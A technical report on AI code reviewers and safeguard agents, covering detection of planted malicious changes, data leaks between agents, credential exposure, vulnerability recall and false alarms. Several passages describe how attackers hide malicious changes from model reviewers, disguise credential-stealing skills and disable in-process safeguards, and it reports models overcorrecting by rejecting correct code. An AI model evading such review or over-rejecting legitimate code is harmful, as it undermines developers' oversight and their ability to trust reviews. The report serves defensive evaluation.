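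When the whole attack appeared in a single change, the tools detected between 42% and 79% of the attacks. The lowest rate came from OpenCodeReview, an open-source tool, running DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the highest came from Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. Detection fell when the attacks were concealed. It also varied between tools running the same model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, detection was 56% in OpenCodeReview, 61% in GitHub Copilot and 67% in Claude Code. Stronger models are now available and might do better.

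A separate model decided whether each review had identified the planted weakness, so a vague warning or an unrelated complaint didn't count. In one case, the reviewer described the harmful changes correctly but wrongly treated them as a deliberate trade-off between security and convenience.

In *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the commercial review tool CodeRabbit blocked 24 of 31 unsafe changes but identified the actual vulnerability in only 16 of those 24. Most of the unsafe changes were incomplete repairs of real vulnerabilities rather than code written to do harm. But an attacker whose change was rejected for the wrong reason could fix the problem the tool had named and resubmit the change with the real vulnerability still in it.

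## Can a safeguard agent prevent information leaks?

A Safeguard agent can prevent some leaks, mainly passwords written into the code and obvious uploads to outside addresses. It misses most leaks that happen while the agents work, because it checks their code but not their messages, memory or logs. It may also miss a leak in the code if it doesn't know who will receive the output and what that person is allowed to see.

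### Where a coding team can leak

| Route | Example | Can an agent that reads only the code see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Data the program sends out | The program uploads customer records to an outside address | Usually, unless the address or the upload command sits in another file |
| Credentials in the code | The Coder pastes a database password into a settings file | Yes, if it receives every file |
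| Printed results | The program prints a table that includes confidential prices | Partly: it sees the print command, but not the data or the reader |
| Messages between agents | The Coder sends the password to the tester | No |
| Shared memory | An agent saves the password in notes that other agents can read | No |
| Tool arguments | An agent puts a customer's details into a web search | No, unless the program itself makes the call |
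| Logs | The framework records the Coder's reasoning, including the password | No, apart from logging commands in the program |

### A harmless script that reveals prices

Suppose the coffee company lets café managers see what it spends on beans in total, but not what each supplier charges. A café manager asks how much the company spent last month. The Writer's script reads the purchase records, adds up the costs and prints the whole table so that the manager can check the sum:

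| Supplier | Sacks | Price per sack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | $50 | $4,000 |
| 2 | 50 | $60 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 40 | $75 | $3,000 |
| Total | 170 | | $10,000 |

The script opens only the file it needs, contacts no other computer and contains no password. A Safeguard that has to answer SAFE or DANGER would reasonably answer SAFE. The same script would be fine for the purchasing manager who negotiates the prices, so the right verdict depends on who the reader is. The Safeguard in AG2's notebook received only the Writer's snippet, which doesn't identify the reader.

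To judge the script, a checker needs to know who asked the question, which columns that person may see and which columns the script will print. The code may not show which columns will be printed, because a command to print the purchase table looks the same whether or not the table has a price column. Keeping the data away from the model, as OptiGuide tried to do, wouldn't prevent the leak, because the program prints the prices directly to the manager. Blocking café managers' access to the price column in the database would stop this leak whatever the Safeguard decided.

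Hiding the price column isn't quite enough, because a manager who sees that 40 sacks cost $3,000 can calculate that each cost $75. Even totals can reveal a price. If the manager asks for last month's total with and without supplier 3, and the answers are $10,000 and $7,000, the difference is the $3,000 paid to supplier 3. A manager who knows that supplier 3 delivered 40 sacks can then calculate the price per sack. The script for each request prints only a permitted total, so a Safeguard that judges one script at a time has no reason to reject either.

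### Leaks between agents

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents passed on data that the task didn't require. It used 1,000 scenarios, divided equally between healthcare, finance, legal and corporate work. In a typical scenario, the agents had access to 29 sensitive fields but needed only three. An agent booking a medical appointment, for example, needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. None of the tasks involved writing code, so the results are only a rough guide to teams of coding agents.

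Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ran each scenario once with a single agent and once with a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. The table shows the share of 4,979 paired runs in which at least one sensitive field leaked.

| Where the data leaked | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | n/a | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | n/a | 46.7% |
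| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final output but exposed more data overall. In 41.7% of the two-agent runs, the messages or memory leaked data but the final output did not. This figure is a share of all two-agent runs, although the paper describes it as the share of violations that an output-only audit misses. Among the runs that leaked anywhere, an output-only audit would have missed about 60% (41.7/68.9).

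El Yagoubi and colleagues count any unnecessary sharing of data between agents as a leak, even if both agents belong to the same company and no outsider reads the message. Such sharing still matters because an attacker could then steal the data from more places.

The 68.8% figure may not apply to other systems. In a separate test without attacks, messages in four frameworks leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. MetaGPT, the only one of the four designed for software development, had the lowest rate. The paper attributes the higher rate in the main experiment to its simulated attacks, but messages in that experiment leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack, so something else must explain the gap.

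El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested several defences on a smaller set of scenarios without attacks. These scenarios had more disclosure in the final output, so the starting rates differ from those above.

| Defence | Final output | Messages and memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy instructions | 19% | 29% |
| Role separation | 22% | 28% |
| Filter on the final output | 1% | 31% |

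Role separation more than halved leaks in the final output but barely changed leaks between agents. The output filter almost eliminated leaks in the output it checked but had no effect on leaks elsewhere. A Safeguard that reads only code likewise can't stop leaks outside the code.

A filter on the messages and memory worked much better. In 120 scenarios, it cut internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the extra failures were in tasks where the agents had a good reason to share the data.

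### How the connections between agents matter

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) varied the number of agents and the connections between them in 485 of the same scenarios. In a star, one coordinator exchanges messages with every worker. In a peer-to-peer team, any agent can message any other. A hierarchy has a lead agent, two coordinators below it and four workers below them. The agents added to the original pair had no permission to see the protected data.

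The table shows how often a protected value reached an added agent when nobody was attacking the system. All the agents ran on Qwen3-32B in the LangGraph framework.

| Team | Scenarios where an added agent received the value |
|---|---|
| Two agents | 0% |
| Star, 7 agents | 35.3% |
| Peer-to-peer, 4 agents | 45.6% |
| Peer-to-peer, 7 agents | 44.1% |
| Peer-to-peer, 10 agents | 44.7% |
| Hierarchy, 7 agents | 49.9% |

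The two-agent result is zero by definition, because that team has no added agents. With attacks, the rate in the hierarchy reached 52.2%. Yet every team had an unauthorised disclosure of some kind in between 60.6% and 62.8% of scenarios, so the larger teams disclosed data about as often as the pair did, but to more agents.

The hierarchy isn't always the worst arrangement. When Ogundoyin and Ikram repeated the test in AutoGen, the rate was 24.7% in the hierarchy and up to 37.5% in the peer-to-peer teams. This is probably because the frameworks pass information along differently. In AutoGen, an agent has to repeat a value in a new message before the next agent can see it, and values often got lost on the way. In the AutoGen hierarchy, added agents received the value in 34.0% of runs when one of them was in direct contact with the agent that held it, but in only 2.8% when the value had to pass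 through another agent first. The extra step made no clear difference in LangGraph, which keeps a shared record that later agents can read.

The choice of model mattered at least as much. In the larger LangGraph teams, the leak rate was 57% to 66% with GPT-5-mini and 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash, so a developer can't predict a team's leak rate from its structure alone.

### Removing text according to who receives it

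Ogundoyin and Ikram also built a filter called RECONS, which applies the kind of rule the supplier script needed. RECONS searches each message for protected values before it reaches its recipient. It uses text patterns for items such as account numbers, a small model for names and similar details, and a language model for sensitive facts in ordinary prose. It then looks up whether the recipient is allowed to have each value.

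If the recipient is allowed to have the value, RECONS leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, it changes the value according to its type. An account number becomes a different number in the same format, which someone with the key can convert back. A name becomes a pseudonym, and a language model rewrites a sensitive passage to remove the protected fact. If none of these methods works, RECONS deletes the text.

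Without a filter, 96.7% of the values that should have been hidden were readable in 405 scenarios not used to develop the filter. The table compares RECONS with two simpler rules.

| Rule | Unauthorised values still readable | Authorised values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Delete every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| Allow the same fields for every recipient | 29.8% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

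RECONS hid almost as much as blanket deletion and kept far more of what the agents were allowed to share. But most of that advantage came from a list of permitted fields. Also checking the recipient reduced leakage by only about half a percentage point and blocked a few authorised values.

This is a weak test of recipient rules, because only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained a field that the agents could legitimately share. In the coffee company, the purchasing manager may see the prices but the café manager may not, so one list for everyone would fail. The measure of authorised values also has a problem, because the paper reports 0% for a system with no filter, which should keep all of them.

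Of the remaining leaks, 95.5% were values that RECONS failed to detect. It left readable 55.7% of sensitive facts written in prose, compared with 17.6% of names and addresses. Better rules about recipients can't prevent these leaks, because the filter looks up only the values it has detected.

The study didn't measure whether the agents could still complete their tasks. It did score how well meaning was preserved in a sample of 120 altered values, where RECONS scored 83.5% and blanket deletion scored 99.3%. A score that treats deletion as almost harmless is a poor guide to whether a task would still work. The drop of 4.7 percentage points in task completion that El Yagoubi and colleagues found is more useful, although their filter was cruder. Task completion could fall more in a coding team. If a filter replaced a working password with a fake one in the same format, the program would look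 correct but fail to log in.

### Credentials in generated code

Credentials in code are a common leak, and the one a code checker is best placed to catch. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new credentials in public GitHub code in 2025, though GitGuardian sells software that finds them and so has an interest in showing that the problem is large.

According to the report, 3.2% of the commits (saved sets of changes to a project) co-authored by Claude Code in 2025 exposed a credential, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's rate peaked in August at 31 credentials per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December it had fallen to 13, the same as for humans. GitGuardian links the drop to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, although the rate had started falling before then.

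The annual figure of 3.2% is higher than the worst month, which can't be right if both measure the same thing, so the monthly trend is the better guide. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as human ones for much of the year, so each had more chances to contain a mistake. GitGuardian also points out that a person controls each commit and may have asked for the credential to be included.

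In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for security flaws in code from seven agent frameworks, all running on GPT-4o-mini. They found 170 cases in which a program passed the available functional checks but was insecure, and 10 of these were credentials written into the code. The surrounding login code was often correct, so a reviewer checking whether the program works could easily miss such a credential.

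In most of the multi-agent teams' failures, a Reviewer had checked the code but rarely flagged the flaw. However, the study examined only flaws that remained in the final code, so it didn't measure how many the Reviewers had caught earlier. The model is also old, and the researchers gave the agents no extra security instructions.

Agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can install, accidentally expose credentials more often by printing them than by including them in code. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and found that 520 leaked credentials. Of the 1,371 accidental problems, 1,007 involved printing or logging sensitive data.

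One skill printed the tokens that gave it access to a user's Google account. In an ordinary program, only the person at the terminal would normally see them. But an agent framework feeds the printed text back to the model, so anyone who can question the agent, or plant instructions in a page it reads, may be able to extract the tokens.

Chen and colleagues could identify the leak from the code alone in only 20.6% of the affected skills, and in 76.3% they had to read the code together with the written instructions. One malicious skill was described in its instructions as a weather forecast tool, but its script read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker. A Safeguard that received only the script might catch this leak, but it couldn't tell that a weather skill had no reason to use the file.

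Another 107 skills had credentials written into their files, and about 72% showed signs of AI assistance in their development history. Chen and colleagues don't report this percentage for skills without leaks, so the 72% doesn't show that AI assistance made leaks more likely.

Any check for credentials has to happen before the code is published. After developers removed credentials from their projects, Chen and colleagues still found them in more than 50 independent copies. Owners can make a leaked credential useless by revoking it, but many don't. Of the working credentials that GitGuardian found in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026.

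### Secret scanners and model reviewers

A secret scanner is an ordinary program that searches code for text that looks like a credential. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025) describes several, including TruffleHog and Gitleaks. Many credentials are easy to recognise because they have a fixed format, such as the Amazon keys that start with the letters AKIA. A scanner gives the same result every time it checks the same code, and an attacker can't use a misleading comment to stop it from raising an alarm, as Bowers and colleagues did with a model.

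A scanner can miss credentials whose format it isn't programmed to detect. GitHub blocks many common credentials before they become public, but GitGuardian found that keys from newer companies were more likely to get through. It counted 113,000 newly leaked keys for the AI company DeepSeek in 2025. A password such as "roastery2" has no special format, but a language model could recognise it from how the program uses it. A model could also tell a real password from a placeholder in an example.

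None of these studies ran a scanner and a Reviewer agent on the same agent-written code. In the closest comparison, El Yagoubi and colleagues tested ways of detecting leaks in 1,000 pieces of text. Pattern matching found 18% of the leaks with almost no false alarms. Adding a language model raised this to 93%, with a false alarm rate of 4.8%.

That gap would probably be much smaller for credentials. Most of the leaks in that benchmark were paraphrased facts, such as a remark that a patient was receiving treatment for diabetes. A program can't paraphrase a password, because the login would fail, but it can disguise one. Chen and colleagues found a skill that stored its credential in an encoding that anyone could decode but a simple pattern search might miss.

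### The checker also receives the data

When a Safeguard reads code, everything in that code also goes to the company that runs its model, and perhaps into a log of the conversation. If the Safeguard quotes a password it found when explaining a rejection, it copies the password into another message. Ogundoyin and Ikram added only workers and coordinators to their teams, but a Safeguard is also an extra recipient of information.

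An agent can leak sensitive data through its logs even when it decides not to send that data to a tool. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked tool arguments and logs in 100 scenarios per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent sensitive data to tools in 74% of scenarios, but its logs contained sensitive data in 85% because they also recorded its reasoning.

A Reviewer's questions could cause more leaks. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that when one agent asked another to confirm a particular value, 25.9% of those turns disclosed protected data, compared with less than 3% of turns of any other kind. They didn't test Reviewers, but a Reviewer asks this kind of question when it asks the Coder whether a password is the real one.

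Giving the Safeguard more information would help it recognise leaks, but it could then leak that information itself. Showing it labels instead of values would limit this risk. To reject the supplier script, it has to detect that the price column would reach a café manager, which it can do without seeing that supplier 3 charges $75. Likewise, a scanner could replace each credential with a marker before the Safeguard reads the code, so that the Safeguard still sees where a password was.

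*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) goes further and argues for keeping credentials out of the model's input, which would protect them even if an attacker took control of the checker. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) examined five security incidents and identified two related weaknesses. The agent and every program it starts can read its credentials, and the safeguard runs inside the process it is meant to control, so an attacker who takes over the agent can also disable the safeguard. AG2's notebook has both weaknesses. A malicious program that the Safeguard wrongly approved could read the user's OpenAI key and then tamper with the code that performs the next check.

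## How many real vulnerabilities do security reviewers find?

In tests on real codebases, the best security reviewers found between half and four-fifths of the known vulnerabilities, depending on the code, the model and the instructions. In one of these tests, another recent model found fewer than a fifth. Companies that run automated reviewers every day publish how many problems the reviewers report and how often developers act on those reports, but they rarely publish how many vulnerabilities the reviewers miss.

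### Why short programs are too easy

A short HumanEval solution can be reviewed on its own, but a function in a company's codebase may be safe or dangerous depending on code elsewhere. Suppose the coffee company's invoice service returns any requested invoice because a separate login service has already checked that the café owns it. A Coder then adds a second route to the invoices for a mobile app, and this route skips the login service. The new code contains no dangerous command and looks like the safe code around it. A Reviewer can find the flaw only if it has information about which service enforces the access rule and detects that the new route bypasses that service.

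The number of files a flaw involves seems to affect whether reviewers catch it more than the amount of code they have to read. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities. The models found about 70% of the flaws whose cause lay in one file, but under 40% of those that involved five or more files. This gap held among changes of similar size, and the size of the change itself made little difference.

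### How the Airbnb study built its test

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) used vulnerabilities that Airbnb, the researchers' employer, had confirmed and fixed in its own software. The reports came from Airbnb's security engineers, penetration testers hired to try to break in, and outsiders rewarded for reporting flaws through a bug bounty programme. Authorisation flaws, which let people do things they have no permission to do, were heavily over-represented, so the researchers sampled them separately.

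The labelling relies on the fact that a vulnerability must be in the code just before its fix and gone just after. For each report, a language model looked for the described flaw in both versions, and the researchers kept the case only if the model found it in the first but not the second. This produced 49 cases. The method takes little effort, but it favours flaws that a model can recognise from a description.

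In these 49 cases, the reviewer audited the repository as it stood just before the fix. To also test the more common job of reviewing a change before it merges, the researchers looked for the pull request that had introduced each flaw. A model proposed likely candidates and one of the researchers checked them by hand, which left 40 cases. They excluded flaws that took several changes to create, for example when one change adds vulnerable code behind a switch and a later one turns the switch on. The attackers in *MOSAIC-Bench* used much the same pattern. Such flaws are probably harder to catch when reviewing one change at a time, so the 40 cases may be easier than real work.

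The reviewing agent followed the instructions from Airbnb's live review system. It had up to 60 turns to read files, list folders and search for filenames, and it wasn't told whether the code contained a flaw. A judge agent running on GPT-5.5 then compared the reviewer's findings with the original report. The judge answered yes, no or unknown to whether a developer who acted on the findings would have substantially mitigated the known flaw, and only a yes counted as a discovery.

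### What the reviewers found

The table shows the discoveries before and after the researchers tuned the instructions.

| Model | Changes, original | Changes, tuned | Repositories, original | Repositories, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21 of 40 (52.5%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) | 30 of 49 (61.2%) | 33 of 49 (67.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 of 40 (32.5%) | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 35 of 49 (71.4%) | 34 of 49 (69.4%) |
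| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 7 of 40 (17.5%) | 18 of 49 (36.7%) | 22 of 49 (44.9%) |

The paper's main results are 57% for GPT-5.5 on changes (95% confidence interval 42% to 72%) and 69% for Sonnet 4.6 on repositories (56% to 81%). Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better before tuning. With so few cases, most of the differences between models could be due to chance. Only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on changes remains statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

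The agent's instructions differed between repositories and changes, so the higher scores on repositories don't show that auditing a whole codebase is easier than reviewing a change. For changes, the agent was told to report only newly introduced flaws and to prefer missing a theoretical problem over raising a false alarm. For repositories, it was told to audit thoroughly and was given worked examples of flaws common at Airbnb. It also received a list of files to start from, which the paper calls modified files. If these are the files that the fix later changed, the agent started in the right place, an advantage it wouldn't have in a real audit.

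### Why they missed the rest

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri read the traces, which record every file an agent opened and every reply it gave, and found that Opus 4.7 returned an empty report on 12 of the 40 changes without opening any files. These were mostly small changes, such as a new parameter, a feature switch or an edit to a settings file, and authorisation flaws often enter a codebase through changes like these. When the repository instructions required Opus 4.7 to explore, it made almost three times as many tool calls and found about twice as large a share of the flaws. In repositories, GPT-5.5 used up its turns on neighbouring files that had nothing to do with security.

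In other cases, the agent saw the flawed code but didn't work out what an attacker could do with it. One change let callers bypass an authorisation check. Sonnet 4.6 described the code as an unconventional approach, while GPT-5.5 concluded that anyone could trigger a privileged operation on behalf of any user without logging in. Sonnet 4.6 also tended to stop when it saw a protection nearby, such as an access check on a similar function, without confirming that it covered the code in question. But in three cases, GPT-5.5 opened a file that loaded data in a well-known unsafe way, which can let an attacker run code, and reported nothing. Sonnet 4.6 reliably flagged the same pattern.

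A finding can also be correct but useless to a developer. Someone who reads that a piece of code is unconventional may tidy it up or ignore it, but has no reason to treat it as a security hole. More often, the agent reported nothing. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 returned no findings on 74% of the changes where they missed the flaw, and Opus 4.7 on 90%. The instructions required agents to omit any finding with a confidence below 0.7, so they may have suspected some of these flaws without reporting them. A lower threshold might recover those findings but also produce more false alarms.

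In repositories, by contrast, Sonnet 4.6 reported an average of five problems in each of nine cases that counted as misses, but none was the one in the original report. In one case, the known flaw exposed private messages through one part of a service, and the agent reported missing access checks in five related parts. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri argue that the score therefore understates the agent's usefulness. That may be true, but they didn't check whether the other findings were real.

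All three models consistently missed four kinds of flaw:

- errors in business rules, and ways to exhaust a system's resources
- outside libraries with known vulnerabilities
- responses containing fields that only some people may see
- user input that passes through several services before it does damage

A stronger model might trace the input further, but the code alone doesn't show which fields are confidential, as with the supplier prices.

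### How far to trust the Airbnb scores

To tune the instructions, GPT-5.5 read the traces and the original reports for the missed cases and proposed revisions. The researchers then tested the new instructions on the same cases, so the results can't show whether an improvement would carry over to other flaws. The improvements were also small. GPT-5.5 caught two more cases when reviewing code changes and three more when reviewing repositories, which is within the variation expected between runs. The untuned score of 52.5% is therefore a fairer estimate of how well GPT-5.5 reviews code changes at Airbnb than the tuned score of 57%.

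A bigger concern is that GPT-5.5 judged its own findings as well as those of the other models, and the researchers haven't compared its verdicts with human ones at scale. The judge returned "unknown" for seven of Sonnet 4.6's reviews of changes, but for only one from each of the other two models. If a human had accepted all seven, Sonnet 4.6 would have been credited with 20 of the 40 flaws, one fewer than GPT-5.5. The gap between these two models could therefore come largely from how the judge classified their reports.

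Each model ran once per case, and all the code came from one company, with its own frameworks and habits. The study measured only recall, so the scores don't show how many false alarms the agents raised.

### Newer models on public code

Yang and colleagues tested more recent models on their 265 changes, which come from nine large projects written in C, C++ and Rust, including Firefox and OpenSSL. To validate most cases, they ran the same attack on the code before the change, after the change and after the fix, and required it to work only on the second version. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the reviews and gave credit only when a finding explained the cause of the flaw.

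| Model | Flaws found, of 265 | Recall | Changes with no finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 5 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 198 | 74.7% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 157 | 59.2% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 41 |
| GPT-6 luna | 147 | 55.5% | 42 |
| MiniMax M3 | 86 | 32.5% | 53 |

The top four are statistically tied, and all did far better than Basu and Staron's best workflow, which diagnosed 44% with a small open model. GPT-6 sol also improved clearly on the earlier GPT-5.6 sol. With the same tools and settings, it found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol missed, and missed only four that GPT-5.6 sol found.

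These scores don't show how the newer models would do at Airbnb. The models found nearly three-quarters of the memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, but only about half of the logic errors. Airbnb's cases included many missing access checks, which are logic errors. The tested flaws are also public, so a model may have seen some of them in training, although recall was not clearly lower for flaws fixed after a model's training data ended.

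In 68% of the misses, the reviewer reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described the wrong cause. In one nine-line change to curl, a widely used data transfer tool, the code kept using memory after releasing it. All eight models commented on the right file, but four reported that the program had failed to release the memory, which is nearly the opposite of the real problem.

A reviewer may also list a correct finding below others. Grok 4.6's reports identified 78% of the flaws, but the first finding identified the flaw in only 46% to 56% of cases. The second figure is a range because the judge's explanations didn't always make clear which finding it had credited.

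All eight models combined still missed 23 flaws. If their misses had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The models therefore tend to miss the same flaws, which limits the gain from combining reviewers here too.

One security-focused tool lowered recall and another raised it. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall from 55.8% to 47.5%, mainly because more reviews returned no findings. Yang and colleagues used it only to scan the code, but the full product can also test suspected flaws by running the program. Anthropic's Defending Code tool raised Claude Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 percentage points on the cases it completed, at about ten times the cost. It found all ten flaws that depended on the timing of simultaneous operations, while no model without it found more than six. It also reported more problems per change, but as in the Airbnb study,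 nobody measured how many of the extra ones were real.

### What companies have measured in daily use

The closest thing to a hit rate for deployed reviewers comes from a test on past incidents. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes how Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to incidents and had Codex review them. The engineers responsible for those incidents judged that Codex's comments would have made a difference in more than ten cases, about 22%. The test was hard because human reviewers had already approved all these changes. But the engineers knew what had gone wrong, which makes a vague comment look more helpful than it would have at the time.

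Anthropic reports a somewhat higher figure for its own code. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Clinton estimates that the company's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, but doesn't give the number of incidents or explain how Anthropic reached the estimate. Both figures cover bugs of every kind, so neither is a detection rate for vulnerabilities.

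More companies publish how often developers act on a reviewer's comments. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for changes written entirely by Codex and 53% for those written by people. OpenAI compares these two rates to check whether a coder is learning to get around a reviewer built on the same model, and considers them similar enough to be reassuring.

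In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao compared six products on public projects, using a model to judge whether developers had addressed each comment before merging. The share of comments addressed ranged from 31% for Gemini Code Assist to 78% for Bugbot, which is made by Zhao's employer, Cursor. GitHub Copilot reached 47% and Codex 45%. GitHub also tracks whether developers address Copilot's comments, but *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* doesn't give the rate. It reports only that Copilot comments in 71% of reviews.

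Zhao counts a comment as a false positive if developers didn't address it, but a developer in a hurry may ignore a real bug or follow a harmless suggestion that fixes nothing. The choice of measure makes a large difference. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. If an engineer disagrees with a finding but doesn't mark it, the finding counts in the reviewer's favour under Anthropic's measure and against the reviewer in Cursor's comparison.

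Figures for security alone are rarer. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, has a review agent that checks only security. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), this agent reported 11,985 problems in 30 days, 484 of them critical. People overrode the whole review system on 0.6% of merge requests, but the system favours approval, so they seldom had a reason to. Cloudflare doesn't report how many of the security findings were real or how many vulnerabilities the agent missed.

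Cloudflare sends a code change to all its specialist agents if it exceeds 100 lines or touches a file whose name suggests it is security-related. A change of ten lines or fewer to any other file normally gets one general reviewer and a coordinator. This saves money, but authorisation flaws at Airbnb were often in small changes that looked routine.

OpenAI likewise reports that Codex Security found 792 critical problems in 1.2 million commits over 30 days, but doesn't estimate how many it missed. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the precision of the design company Figma's security reviewer rose from 15% to 80% after engineers hand-labelled false alarms from eight weeks of changes. A second review step then raised recall by roughly 30%. InfoQ (2026) adds that Figma's agents found more than 100 previously unknown vulnerabilities, including two critical ones that traditional tools had missed.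 Neither account gives the recall before or after the second step, so the 30% rise could have been from 20% to 26% or from 60% to 78%.

None of these companies has published how many vulnerabilities pass its automated review and are found later, which would be the most useful number. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged changes later needed a bug fix, but they don't say how many fewer. A company that links its vulnerability reports to the changes that caused them, as Airbnb does, could count the vulnerabilities its reviewer missed.

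## What do false alarms and misjudged code cost?

A single false alarm usually takes a few minutes and a few model calls to deal with, so the bigger problem is how many there are. Nearly all code changes are harmless, so even an accurate checker can raise far more false alarms than true ones, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop reading the alarms. Many checkers also aren't that accurate. In a 2026 test, every model rejected at least a fifth of the correct programs it read.

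### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company checks 10,000 code changes, 10 of which are malicious. Its checker catches all 10 and passes 99.19% of the clean changes, the rate Bowers and colleagues measured for their security agent. The checker would also flag about 81 of the 9,990 clean changes, so only 10 of its roughly 91 flags would be correct.

The table shows the same checker on different mixtures of 10,000 changes.

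| Malicious changes | Caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | about 40 | 99% |
| 100 | 100 | about 80 | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | about 81 | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | about 81 | 1% |

If π is the share of changes that are malicious, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

Precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

A balanced test set inflates a checker's precision and F1 because it contains so little clean code for each malicious item. Researchers reasonably use balanced sets because a realistic sample would contain too few attacks to measure recall. Recall and the false alarm rate still apply to similar code elsewhere, but precision and F1 don't. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends recalculating precision for the real share of positive cases, as in the table.

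Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even more misleading. A checker that approved all 10,000 changes without reading them would be correct 99.9% of the time, while the one that catches every attack is correct only 99.19% of the time.

The 0.81% rate is uncertain because it comes from only four false alarms in 492 verdicts on short exercises. The true rate could easily be twice as high.

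Datadog has a similar volume of real changes. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe a system that checks nearly 10,000 pull requests a week for malicious intent. Early prototypes had a false alarm rate of over 10%, which would mean about 1,000 a week. After six months of work, the rate was below 0.03%, or about three a week. Much of the improvement came from listing known false alarms in the instructions and excluding patterns that are normally safe, such as demo environments.

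Lamb and colleagues also report just over 93.5% balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of clean changes passed. If this figure and the earlier one come from the same test, recall was about 87%, and roughly one malicious change in eight got through.

### When models reject correct code

A reviewer can also raise a false alarm by judging that correct code fails its requirements, an error called overcorrection. Jin and Chen (2026) studied it in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, using more than 700 Python tasks from HumanEval and two similar benchmarks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. Five models read the requirement and one program, without running it, and decided whether it met the requirement.

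Jin and Chen tried three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table shows the percentage error rates on HumanEval.

| Model | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix | Buggy code accepted, verdict only | Buggy code accepted, with explanation and fix |
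|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

The longest prompt led every model to reject more correct code on all three benchmarks than a prompt that asked only for a verdict. On HumanEval, it led GPT-4o to reject four more buggy programs but also 77 more correct ones. Asking for an explanation alone had mixed effects.

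Of these wrong rejections, 4,190 came with a stated reason. In 48% of those cases, the reason was a supposed logic error, often without an example input that would trigger it. In another 14%, it was a requirement that the task did not contain. Style and speed were rarely the reason.

Even when a reviewer is right to reject code, its explanation can mislead the Coder. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, it named the right type of bug in its explanation only 59% of the time.

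These models are old, and overcorrection also depends on the setup. When Bowers and colleagues added a GPT-4.1-mini Reviewer to their Coder and tester, the number of model calls for the 164 HumanEval problems rose by 182. The first reviews account for 164 of those calls, which leaves 18 for extra rewrites and repeat reviews, so the Reviewer can't have rejected many programs.

Detecting overcorrection takes different evidence from detecting a false security alarm. If a reviewer says that a program gives the wrong answer for a certain input, a developer can run the program on that input and compare the result with the requirement. If a reviewer warns that some input would let an attacker do harm, a few harmless runs don't disprove the warning.

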